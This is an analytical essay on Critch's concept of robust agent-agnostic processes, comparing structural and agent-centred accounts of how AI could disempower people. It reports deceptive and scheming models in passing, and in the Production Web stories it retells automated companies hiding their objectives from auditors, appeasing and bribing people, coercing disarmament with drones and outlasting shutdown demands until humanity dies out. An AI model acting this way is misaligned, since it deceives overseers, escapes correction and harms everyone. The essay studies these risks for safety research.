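# Robust agent-agnostic processes: structure, selection and misalignment in accounts of AI disempowerment

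## Structural and agent-centred accounts of how AI could disempower people

In the literature on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them and to their society. Researchers give two kinds of explanation for how AI might cause it. An agent-centred account starts from the goals, beliefs and abilities of particular agents, usually focusing on an AI system that pursues something the people responsible for it do not want. A structural account starts from roles, incentives and relations, such as who competes with whom, who depends on whom, and what happens to a company or state that holds back while others press on. In such an account, harm can occur without anyone intending it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name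 "robust agent-agnostic process", or RAAP, to a process among several agents that tends to reach the same outcome whichever of them carry out its steps. Without a clear view of both kinds of explanation, it is hard to judge whether the concept of a RAAP joins them or is simply structural.

A price war between two petrol stations shows the difference. Suppose the stations face each other across a road, buy fuel at €1.50 a litre, sell it at €1.70, and split daily sales of 10,000 litres. Each earns €1,000 a day. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it earns 19 cents on each of 10,000 litres, or €1,900, and its rival earns nothing. The rival can win back half the trade by matching the cut, or all of it by going a cent lower. Each station still has this incentive to undercut the other at €1.65 and at €1.60, so the price falls towards €1.50, and both owners make almost no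 profit although both would have preferred to stay at €1.70.

An agent-centred explanation of the slide cites an owner's motives, such as greed or a wish to put her neighbour out of business. A structural explanation cites the identical fuel, the prices on large signs and the drivers' lack of loyalty, which would create the same incentives even if two kinder people ran the stations. Evidence can help decide between the two explanations. If the price settles just above €1.50, the incentives are enough to explain it. If one station sells at €1.40 and loses ten cents on every litre, the incentives are not enough, and the natural guess is that its owner means to ruin the other station and raise her price afterwards.

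### An AI system with the wrong goals

The agent-centred account of AI risk rests on the idea of alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined it narrowly: an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns A's motives, not its competence. An assistant who buys apples because she thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. Learning more about H would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, since it is not quite clear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. It seemed wrong to him to equate a system's motive with the objective its training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet people do not aim to have as many descendants as possible.

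Under this definition, a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what its operator wants. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano gave the stock example of a system that works to ensure there are many paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing.

An AI system's principal, a term borrowed from economics, is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Single-agent alignment is the degree to which one AI system does what its principal wants. This definition is a little wider than Christiano's because it includes results as well as motives, but it too covers only one system and one principal, leaving aside what everyone else wants. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, thinks this restriction hides most of the difficulty. He traces misalignment to three interacting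 sources (objectives, information and principals). Instead of asking whether a system is aligned, he would ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this.

The claim that misaligned AI would disempower humanity needs further argument, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the premises. One premise is that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents. Another is that such agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power. The argument works only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. According to the paper, the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith applies the word to unintended behaviour that arises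 from problems with a system's objectives. A chatbot that tends to flatter its users could qualify under either definition, which makes the first premise easy to grant but gives no support to the second. The second premise needs a much stronger sense of the word, such as what the paper calls "catastrophic underweighting", in which agents attach significantly less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than would be desirable. Anyone who adopts the stronger sense must then show that developers will build and deploy such agents, which is much harder than showing that some chatbots flatter their users.

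### Accident, misuse and structure

The structural account entered AI policy discussions as an objection to the way analysts had come to divide the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, in the clearest cases out of malice, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person or machine closest to the harm. Structure, their term for the environment and incentives within which people make decisions, lies further back in the chain.

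Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on a prominent reading of the war's origins, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows the kind of cause they have in mind, because the trains ran as their engineers intended and nobody misused them.

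The perspectives differ on what change would have prevented the harm. For misuse, it is a change in the malicious user's motives or access, and for an accident, it is a more careful or more competent engineer. In both cases, one agent could have greatly reduced the risk by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the RAAP concept, applied the same idea to economics in a forum comment. He proposed looking at whether a market has monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether unions exist before considering what particular firms may do.

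AI can change structures, and structures can change what people do with AI. For example, better data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its ability to strike back, would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Structural pressures also contributed to a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

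The logic of the petrol station example also applies to autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue such weapons only if its adversaries did so and the speed of their machines put American forces at a disadvantage. If two governments both reason this way, each can acquire weapons that neither wanted once it suspects the other of having started.

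People then began using "structural risk" to mean several different things. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) responded that structure is first of all a perspective. One can take any risk, including accidents and misuse, and ask which incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do harm. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk. They also identified two groups of cases that this perspective helps reveal. In the first, incentives underlie an AI risk, as with Uber's brake, or when researchers seeking reputation spread models that others misuse. In the second, AI adds to a risk that need not involve AI at the moment of harm, as with the nuclear crisis above. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, added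 a third group to these two, harmful feedback loops, in which technical and social changes keep amplifying each other. He admits that the three groups pose something of a chicken-and-egg problem, since each interaction sets off others.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers nonetheless use structure as a category. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list four areas of risk: misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks. They divide accidents into mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm, and misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Shah and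 colleagues acknowledge that real cases will often mix these areas. They leave structural risks out of their plan on the ground that these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

### One or many principals, one or many systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to one or more AI systems. They distinguish four arrangements, labelled by the number of humans and then the number of systems. Single-agent alignment describes the simplest of the four.

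| Arrangement | Humans who delegate | AI systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | one | one | a person with one assistant |
| Single/multi | one | several | a company that runs a fleet of software agents |
| Multi/single | several | one | ministries that share one planning system |
| Multi/multi | several | several | rival banks, each with its own trading programs |

An institution can count as a "single" human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger do not specify when an institution meets that condition.

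Critch and Krueger also doubt that a single/single arrangement, in which one system serves one principal, would last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in its control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it because the stakes are higher. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups will have reasons to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. If it holds, a method for aligning one system with one principal will soon be used in a world of many systems and many principals, and it is unclear whether people could manage that world by ordinary means. As a hopeful precedent, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and was signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the "flash crash"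 of 6 May 2010, when competing investors' trading algorithms together produced one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. They decline to predict which precedent AI will follow, but recommend preparing for an outcome like the flash crash.

A unipolar scenario has one dominant power, and a multipolar scenario has several powerful actors, none of which controls the others. This distinction differs from the ARCHES scheme, although the two are easily confused. A government that ruled the world through thousands of AI systems would be a unipolar scenario, but single/multi in the ARCHES scheme. Price wars and arms races need at least two independent parties, so explanations modelled on them apply most directly to multipolar scenarios.

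### What each account leaves out

An analyst who asks only whether each AI system is aligned with its principal can overlook outcomes that nobody chose. Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage machine-learning development online, but the system lacks one key ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm. Group A's system learns of it, and humanity can no longer stop the combination. Neither group developed the dangerous system on its own, and each may have had good local reasons to continue its work.

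AI can also disempower people who delegated nothing to it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) observes that alignment research has largely studied one agent serving one user in isolation. In shared spaces, an assistant that helps its user can reduce what a bystander is able to do, even when no one intends harm. The paper links such cases to "gradual disempowerment", a slow erosion of human agency. The ARCHES table doesn't cover the bystander, who is not the principal of any AI system. Groups of AI systems raise a similar worry. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) concludes that alignment "does not compose by default". The evidence for that conclusion has gaps. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which shares the worry, concedes that the studies it cites use different notions of alignment and that none of them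 establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

The structural account has the opposite weakness. It works best where agents are interchangeable, but an AI system with its own goals may not be. Shah and colleagues include deception and scheming under misalignment, and give the example of a model whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. Less intense competition might give developers more time to catch such a model, but the incentives around the model do not explain why it deceives. Replacing that one model with an honest one might remove the danger altogether.

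Talk of structure can also excuse people too easily. In a comment on Krueger's *Why I Hate the "Accident vs. Misuse" AI X-Risk Dichotomy* (2023), Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Uber's engineers worked under pressure, but they also chose to disable a brake. A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone complained that even "accident" was too kind a word for that. Clarke largely conceded the point, replying that the scheme now seemed to him mostly a confusing abstraction, because when things go wrong the cause can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often all three.

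Clarke and Whittlestone describe the structural perspective, in a footnote, as essentially the same idea as Critch's RAAP. Critch claims more for RAAP. He calls structural risk "a fairly agent-agnostic perspective" but finds that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to control loops, the feedbacks that push a process back on course after a disturbance. He also regards agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations as complementary, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. Agent-focused explanations suggest giving every agent strong preferences against the marginalisation of humans, while agent-agnostic ones suggest easing the competition between agents. He thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary. But the analogy may overstate how well the two kinds of explanation fit together, and it is unclear whether one notion can cover both of the possible cases.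 If better preferences in every AI system would avert the catastrophe, the outcome depends on the agents. If they would not, it is hard to see what the agents' goals contribute to the explanation.

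## What makes a process robust and agent-agnostic

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (31 March 2021), Critch's first example of such a process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she takes steps to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because "leader" and "follower" are roles that different people can fill, and the group reaches the restaurant whoever is leading. People change places along the way, and whoever is in front takes more responsibility for knowing and choosing the path, while those at the back tend to just follow.

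Critch describes this indifference more strongly in some places than in others. He introduces RAAPs as processes that tend to play out "irrespective of which agents execute which steps", but describes the roles in the walk as only "somewhat agnostic" about who fills them. In his conclusion, he calls the processes "not particularly sensitive" to which agents carry them out. The weaker wording fits the walk better, since a leader with no sense of direction might take everyone to the river.

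Critch adds that if you want to stop one person from going to the restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of it than to change only her mind. He conjectures that something similar may be true of certain processes that end in human extinction, so that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not avert them and might even be harder than changing the structure of society as a whole.

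### Control loops

Critch reasons that a robust agent-agnostic process probably keeps going because of a control loop, or corrective feedback. The sociologist John Levi Martin (2016), in *Field Theory and Self-Organization*, describes one such loop, the thermostat. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, because the metals contract at different rates. At a certain temperature the strip touches a plate and completes a circuit, which turns on the heater. As the room warms, the strip straightens and breaks the circuit. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer.

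On the walk, the gap between the stray and the group corresponds to the room temperature. When she sees the others getting farther ahead, she walks faster until she catches up. This loop extends beyond any single walker, since it depends on the others staying in sight as well as on her eyes and legs, but it also depends on her wanting to be with them.

Critch recommends looking for control loops outside the usual agents in stories about the future. His main example is competitive pressure to produce, which drives events in his Production Web stories about an economy of automated companies. Anyone who identifies such a loop can predict a feature of the future, or try to change it, without knowing exactly how it will come about.

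He is right to say "probably", because a process can be robust without any feedback. If an assembly votes 90 to 10 to buy a building, five absentees will not change the result because the majority is so large, even though nothing corrects for their absence. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop a process. Small pushes, such as further absences, add up against a large majority, but a working control loop can undo each push before the next one comes.

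One of Critch's examples involves a different kind of feedback. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularised the idea of tightly coupled systems, whose parts depend on one another so closely that trouble in one quickly spreads. Critch regards building such a system as itself a RAAP, because tight couplings often require more tight couplings to patch the problems they cause. A thermostat returns a room to a set temperature, but this process has no set level to return to, and each step creates a need for the next. Both kinds of feedback can keep a process going after a disturbance, but they call for different remedies. The word "robust" covers both, and Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be better.

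### Mechanisms, fields and roles

Critch summarizes the origin of these processes as "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs." In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules under which people interact, such as the rules of an auction. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose those rules so that people who follow their own interests produce the result the designer wants. The term "field" comes from sociology, and Critch defines it roughly as a social arena in which the surrounding structure, rather than freedom or chance, explains what agents want and do. In his account, the rules of an interaction create an arena with positions in it, people act as their positions lead them to, and the resulting process depends little on who they are. If that is right, preventing dangerous RAAPs and bringing about safe ones are both problems of mechanism design.

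The sociologists Fligstein and McAdam (2010), whose work Critch cites, give a fuller account of fields in *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*. They define a strategic action field as a mid-sized social order in which people or organisations knowingly interact and share an understanding of the field's purpose, its rules, and who has power in it and why. Incumbents have disproportionate influence, and the rules tend to favour them. Challengers have little influence and mostly conform while they wait for an opening. Many fields also have governance units, such as trade associations, which officially oversee compliance with the rules but in practice usually protect the incumbents. A field's boundaries can shift. For example, the 2,500 or so four-year colleges in the United States ordinarily compete in smaller groups of peers, but a bill in Congress that threatened the tax status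 of all of them would make them a single field for as long as the fight lasted.

This theory fits Critch's chain less neatly than his one line suggests. Fligstein and McAdam argue that actors in a field constantly jockey for position, and they reject the idea that a field routinely reproduces itself. A field can move back and forth between a settled state, in which the same actors tend to keep their positions, and an unsettled one, in which even its purpose is open to dispute. They also treat "social skill" as central to the theory and note that individuals and groups visibly affect what happens to them. A field could therefore sustain a robust process while it is settled and lose it in a crisis, when the identity of the challengers might matter a great deal.

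Martin distinguishes fields from the kind of system that a thermostat controls. A system is separate from its environment, and its key relations run one way. In the thermostat's case, the air in the room acts directly on the metal strip, but the strip acts on the air only through the heater. A field consists of "free and largely interchangeable units" with symmetric relations, like drops of water that each pull on their neighbours, and its order comes from those relations alone. Critch's notion combines the interchangeable units of Martin's fields with the self-correction of his systems. The walk has features of both, because each walker keeps close to the others, as a drop does, but only the leader sets the direction.

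Critch's adviser Gilbert, who posted his comment on market structure as tkgilbert, uses "agent-agnostic" for settings with several agents in which roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. He means the decisions responsible for "path-dependent behaviors". A process can be robust even if it is path-dependent, meaning that its end depends on what happened along the way. In the walk, whoever spoke first may have settled which restaurant the group chose, but from then on the group keeps to that choice no matter who leads.

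Gilbert's gloss also differs in type from Critch's definition, because it compares two explanations, whereas Critch's definition concerns what would happen if other agents carried out the steps. For example, the role of shopkeeper may best explain why a shop raised its prices, even if an unusually generous shopkeeper would have kept them low.

### An exact definition

Critch gives no formula for a RAAP, but it is possible to write one. Let the structure *s* consist of the roles and the rules, incentives and relations that connect them. Let *A* be a class of agents, and let an assignment *a* put an agent from *A* in each role. Let *D* be a list of disturbances, which includes the case of no disturbance at all. Finally, let *O* be an outcome, stated in advance together with a date by which it should occur. The process is robust and agent-agnostic, for that class and that list, if

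P(*O* | *s*, *a*, *d*) ≥ 1 − ε for every assignment *a* from *A* and every disturbance *d* in *D*.

As long as the structure stays in place, the outcome has a probability of at least 1 − ε whichever members of *A* fill the roles, even after any of the listed disturbances. The highest failure rate allowed is ε. Varying the disturbance *d* tests robustness, and varying the agents *a* tests agent-agnosticism.

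Suppose four friends walk to the restaurant in single file, ε is 0.05, and the disturbance is that one of them stops to look in a shop window. They always arrive unless Dan, who has no sense of direction, is in front, and then they arrive 85% of the time. Dan is in front in six of the 24 possible orders, so the average is 96.25%. The walk still fails the definition, because in those six orders the probability is below 95%. Anyone who prefers Critch's milder "not particularly sensitive" could use the average instead, but would then have to say how likely each order is, because the average falls if Dan leads more than a quarter of the time.

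Calling a process agent-agnostic tells us little unless we specify *A*, the class of agents under consideration. Almost any process qualifies if *A* is small enough. For example, a bank robbery is agent-agnostic if *A* contains only people who are determined to rob that bank and able to do it. If *A* is large enough, almost no process qualifies, because the class of all possible agents includes some who would do nothing and some who would sabotage the process.

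The price war between the two petrol stations lies between these extremes. If *A* contains only owners who take every chance to earn more today, the price falls towards the cost of €1.50, whichever of them run the stations. If *A* also includes owners who think about future earnings and expect their rival to respond to every cut, the price may stay at €1.70, even though the road, the signs and the fuel are the same. Calling the price war agent-agnostic without specifying which owners *A* contains therefore leaves out most of the claim.

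Moving traits of the agents into *s* can also make a process look more agnostic than it is. If the structure of the walk includes everyone being hungry, hunger can no longer vary from one assignment to the next. It is easy to make the same mistake with "competitive pressure", which consists partly of what rivals can do to a company that holds back and partly of how much the company's managers mind. Only the first belongs in the structure, because the second is a trait of the agents.

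### Trading roles and replacing agents

The phrase "whichever agents" covers two different changes. The same agents can trade roles, or agents with different goals or abilities can take over the roles. We will use "role-swap test" for checking whether the outcome stays the same after the first change, and "replacement test" for checking whether it stays the same after the second. In the formula, the role-swap test shuffles a fixed set of agents among the roles, and the replacement test changes the set.

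The walk to the restaurant passes the role-swap test, at least if Dan stays at home. It fails the replacement test if the new walkers are not hungry. Four people who have just eaten may well go to the cinema instead, even if they start on the same pavement in the same order. The result also depends on how many walkers are replaced. One person who has already eaten will probably come along for the company if her three friends are hungry, and if she strays she will hurry to catch up, just as they would.

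A process can also pass the replacement test but fail the role-swap test if each role has its own entry requirements. A hospital can replace its surgeon with another surgeon and its anaesthetist with another anaesthetist, but the two cannot safely trade places. To cover such cases, the definition needs a separate class of agents for each role. Many workplace processes have this form, and many of them are welcome. Critch, who stresses that "not all RAAPs are bad", points to high-reliability organisations, which manage dangerous work with very few accidents. He credits them with many beneficial agent-agnostic processes and with control loops that keep them operating.

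The example of walkers who change places supports only a claim about trading roles. Critch's conjecture about AI needs a claim about replacement, because aligning an AI system changes its goals, and moving a hungry walker from the front to the back doesn't show what a walker with other goals would do. If aligning a system would leave the outcome unchanged, the example can't explain why. There might be a control loop that works on agents with very different goals, or selection might remove the agents that do not fit. Critch also refers only to aligning "this or that AI system or company", which is like replacing one or two walkers. A process that survives this might still not survive the replacement of them all.

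### Optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) had already given a careful definition of robustness on its own. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that continues to do so despite perturbations. This definition is a proposal, and the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, according to *Defining optimization*, a page on research into the foundations of agency.

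Flint's simplest example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0, calculates how an error measure based on the square of the guess changes as the guess changes, and moves the guess a small step in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error measure is almost flat. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step begins to correct it, and given enough time the program prints the same digits as before. Most software doesn't recover this way, and overwriting an important variable in a busy web server is likely to break something. A building site does recover, since the builders will replace a few walls the day after somebody removes them at night, but a satellite that gets a small push has no tendency to return to its old orbit.

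Flint measures a system's robustness by how many dimensions it can be disturbed along and how large a disturbance it can absorb, which is why the formula for a RAAP needs its list *D*. Every basin also has a boundary, and a system pushed past it does not return. The builders can cope with missing walls, but not with a disturbance that leaves no builders.

The walk is an optimizing system in this sense, because the walkers may start on several streets and tend to end up in one dining room. But an optimizing system need not have interchangeable agents. Flint describes a robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot. The robot can cope if someone pushes the vase aside, but many small changes to the robot would stop it working. The robot and vase together form an optimizing system, but it is not agent-agnostic, because its outcome depends entirely on one agent. Flint uses the term duality for the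 extent to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. Replacing a builder could also count as a perturbation, and many building sites would survive it. Flint's definition does not require an optimizing system to survive such a replacement, whereas a RAAP must survive at least some changes of agents.

Flint's notion of retargetability helps assess Critch's advice to persuade the group rather than one walker. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target. Altering a few memory registers will make the robot take its vase somewhere else, but no such change will stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of its valley. The walk is easy to retarget, because one phone call saying that the kitchen has closed would send the whole group elsewhere. Critch extends the lesson of the walk to other situations in which agents have settled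 on a "fragile consensus". The owners of the two petrol stations have no consensus to change, and to stop their price war they would have to agree on a price, which competition law usually forbids. Robust processes can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to redirect.

### Whether the process is itself an agent

Flint does not assume that an outside agent or mind does the optimizing, and he counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. Critch is also wary of treating RAAPs as agents, which he thinks would introduce more confusion than it is worth. He puts the verb in quotation marks when he writes that competitive pressure does not "care" whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first. A control loop, such as a thermostat, can keep a process on course without beliefs or plans.

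He offers an informal definition for readers who still want to call these processes agents. A larger agent *B* is a RAAP running on several host agents if its Cartesian boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with its implementation in one host. An agent's Cartesian boundary is the line between the agent and the rest of the world, across which it receives observations and acts.

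A company is a natural candidate. Its boundary includes only some of its accountant's activities, because the invoices she approves are part of the company's conduct and her holiday plans are not. If she falls ill, the company still pays its bills. But the definition only distinguishes RAAPs from other agents, so one must first decide that the company is an agent. It also requires little robustness, since a company that could manage without any one employee would meet it even if it would collapse when three left in the same week.

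Critch thinks this framing might lead to interesting research, but he advises against using it to read his stories. A possible reason is that someone who regards the petrol stations' price war as an agent will wonder what it wants and how to change its mind, when there are only two owners, each with a reason to undercut the other.

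## The Production Web and Flash War stories

Critch supports his conjecture about human extinction with stories rather than data. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells four versions of the Production Web, about an economy of automated companies, and two of Flash War, about two heavily armed countries. The versions differ in who does what, how and when, but humanity dies out in all of them. How much we can learn from the stories about robust agent-agnostic processes depends on which details he changes.

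### How the Production Web grows

The first version begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff and even resolve conflicts without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and in some companies replaces the chief executive. Companies that still rely on people for most decisions begin to fall behind.

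The most automated companies negotiate faster and can handle more deals at once. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy by trading with one another. "Precision manufacturing" companies join them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies can keep operating without outside supplies, and Critch calls them a production web. One member develops engineering software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

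Oversight fails gradually. The companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices during the early boom, although the companies appear to be maximizing production in their industries. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts offer little help because antitrust policy is based largely on how companies affect consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods.

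By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs and cannot overcome the facilities' defences. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

### Four versions

| | 1a: management first | 1b: engineering first | 1c: banks adapt | 1d: autonomous organisations |
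|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What software takes over first** | Management | Engineering | Management | Brokering deals between companies |
| **Payments** | Companies leave the banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the companies' business | A new digital currency from the first day |
| **Why governments fail** | They cannot follow the transactions | As in 1a | Countries loosen their rules to attract companies | They react slowly to a change that looks beneficial |
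| **Pace** | Most of the web's workers gone within a few years | As in 1a | As in 1a | People lose control in about the second year |
| **Companies' apparent goal** | Maximum production | Maximum production | Maximum production | Maximum production and exchange |
| **Ending** | Extinction as vital resources run out | The same | The same | The same |

Governments resist more in version 1c, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend and how this will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules, attract more of the companies and grow quickly, so stricter countries must do the same or lose influence. When people call for a shutdown, governments find no way to carry it out without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

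Version 1d moves much faster. CoinMart, a fictional company, launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software to encourage the currency's use. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs), which look for profitable business relationships, broker them by email and take a cut. There are five DAOs by day 30, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies to make them more willing to deal. One builds free houses, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and many existing homeowners receive cars or yachts so they won't press for regulation.

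Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear-armed country to disarm, with armed drones visiting some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days.

Critch returned to the Production Web in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Critch and Russell, 2023). *TASRA* uses the story as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. In this version, the companies pursue a loose mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. Some companies insist on keeping human workers, but they cannot match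 their automated rivals' prices, and almost every company eventually automates fully or closes. The ending is less certain than in the earlier versions. People may manage to shut the web down, which would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Otherwise, they may end up at war with the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

### Whether companies could do without people

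A production web can stop serving people only if its companies can sustain themselves by trading with one another. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, called such an arrangement an "ascended economy" in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor may want to improve the world, its workers to support their families and its chief executive to buy a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund takes it over, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving any human purpose.

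In Alexander's simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, both can expand without human customers. He doubted that such loops would form except by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should end with a person. But he thought a very long chain might go wrong if each company served the next slightly imperfectly. If each of 100 links preserved 98% of what people wanted, and the losses compounded, only about 13% would be left.

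According to Critch and Russell, a loop might form without anyone wanting one because fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies. A builder whose software places orders in seconds will tend to avoid a supplier whose manager takes two days to reply, even if faster suppliers charge the same prices. As more companies do this, those that still employ people lose trade with both customers and suppliers. Critch and Russell compare the dependence that could follow to that of ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest other food and end up protecting the trees.

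*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply to Alexander, argues that steel comes from iron ore, so the robots cannot multiply without human approval if people own the mines. This is a real obstacle for Alexander's two companies, but less of one for the organisations in version 1d, which make deals with mining companies and buy controlling shares in real estate companies. Human ownership is a check only while enough owners refuse to sell, and each owner may have a good reason to accept a generous offer.

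Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent system would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around such machines. The idea is much older than his essay. Critch notes that the self-building factories in version 1d closely resemble Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), in which the survivors of a war struggle to regain control from automatic factories that keep using up resources to supply them.

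### Flash War

Flash War involves deterrence instead of competition for customers. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, such as nuclear arsenals or fleets of autonomous weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, both countries set their systems to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In version 1b, people monitor the systems' output and have public instructions to retaliate in the same way. One system malfunctions and misinforms the team watching it, and again everyone dies.

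Critch identifies the shared process as "the deterrence of major threats with major threats." He accepts that one could also call either war an accident and that more reliable detection would make it less likely, but he considers the threats an essential part of the cause. Suppose, for example, that each country's system has a 1% chance each year of raising a false alarm that starts a war, independently of the other system and of earlier years. Over 50 years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Halving the error rate reduces it to about 39%. If neither country were prepared to retaliate on a warning alone, a false alarm would not start a war.

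By the same calculation, the original 63% would fall to about 10% if the people in version 1b recognised nine out of ten false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov recognised a false alarm when a satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Critch gives his teams the same instructions as the machines in version 1a and does not imagine anyone doubting the warning, so his story leaves out the human judgement that might have made a difference.

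He suspects that a flash war is more likely to cause extinction than a slow one, because a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to intervene. But he thinks a slow war could have the same result if each side kept reluctantly building deadlier robots to target the other's citizens and leaders until nobody was left.

### What the variants test

The Production Web stories differ in the order in which jobs disappear, the institutions that handle the money and the speed of events, but the result is the same. This fits the role-swap test, in which the same agents trade roles, although versions 1a and 1b mostly change the order of events. The replacement test needs agents with different goals or abilities, and Critch never gives the companies a strong and effective concern for human survival. Critics could therefore object that the companies' AI is simply misaligned.

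Some people in the stories have other priorities. The board members are worried but overwhelmed, and some companies in Critch and Russell's version want to keep their human workers. Those companies fail because human labour costs more, but a company could automate every job and still refuse to exhaust the drinking water. None of the stories includes such a company, so they don't show whether its rivals would drive it out of business, or how quickly.

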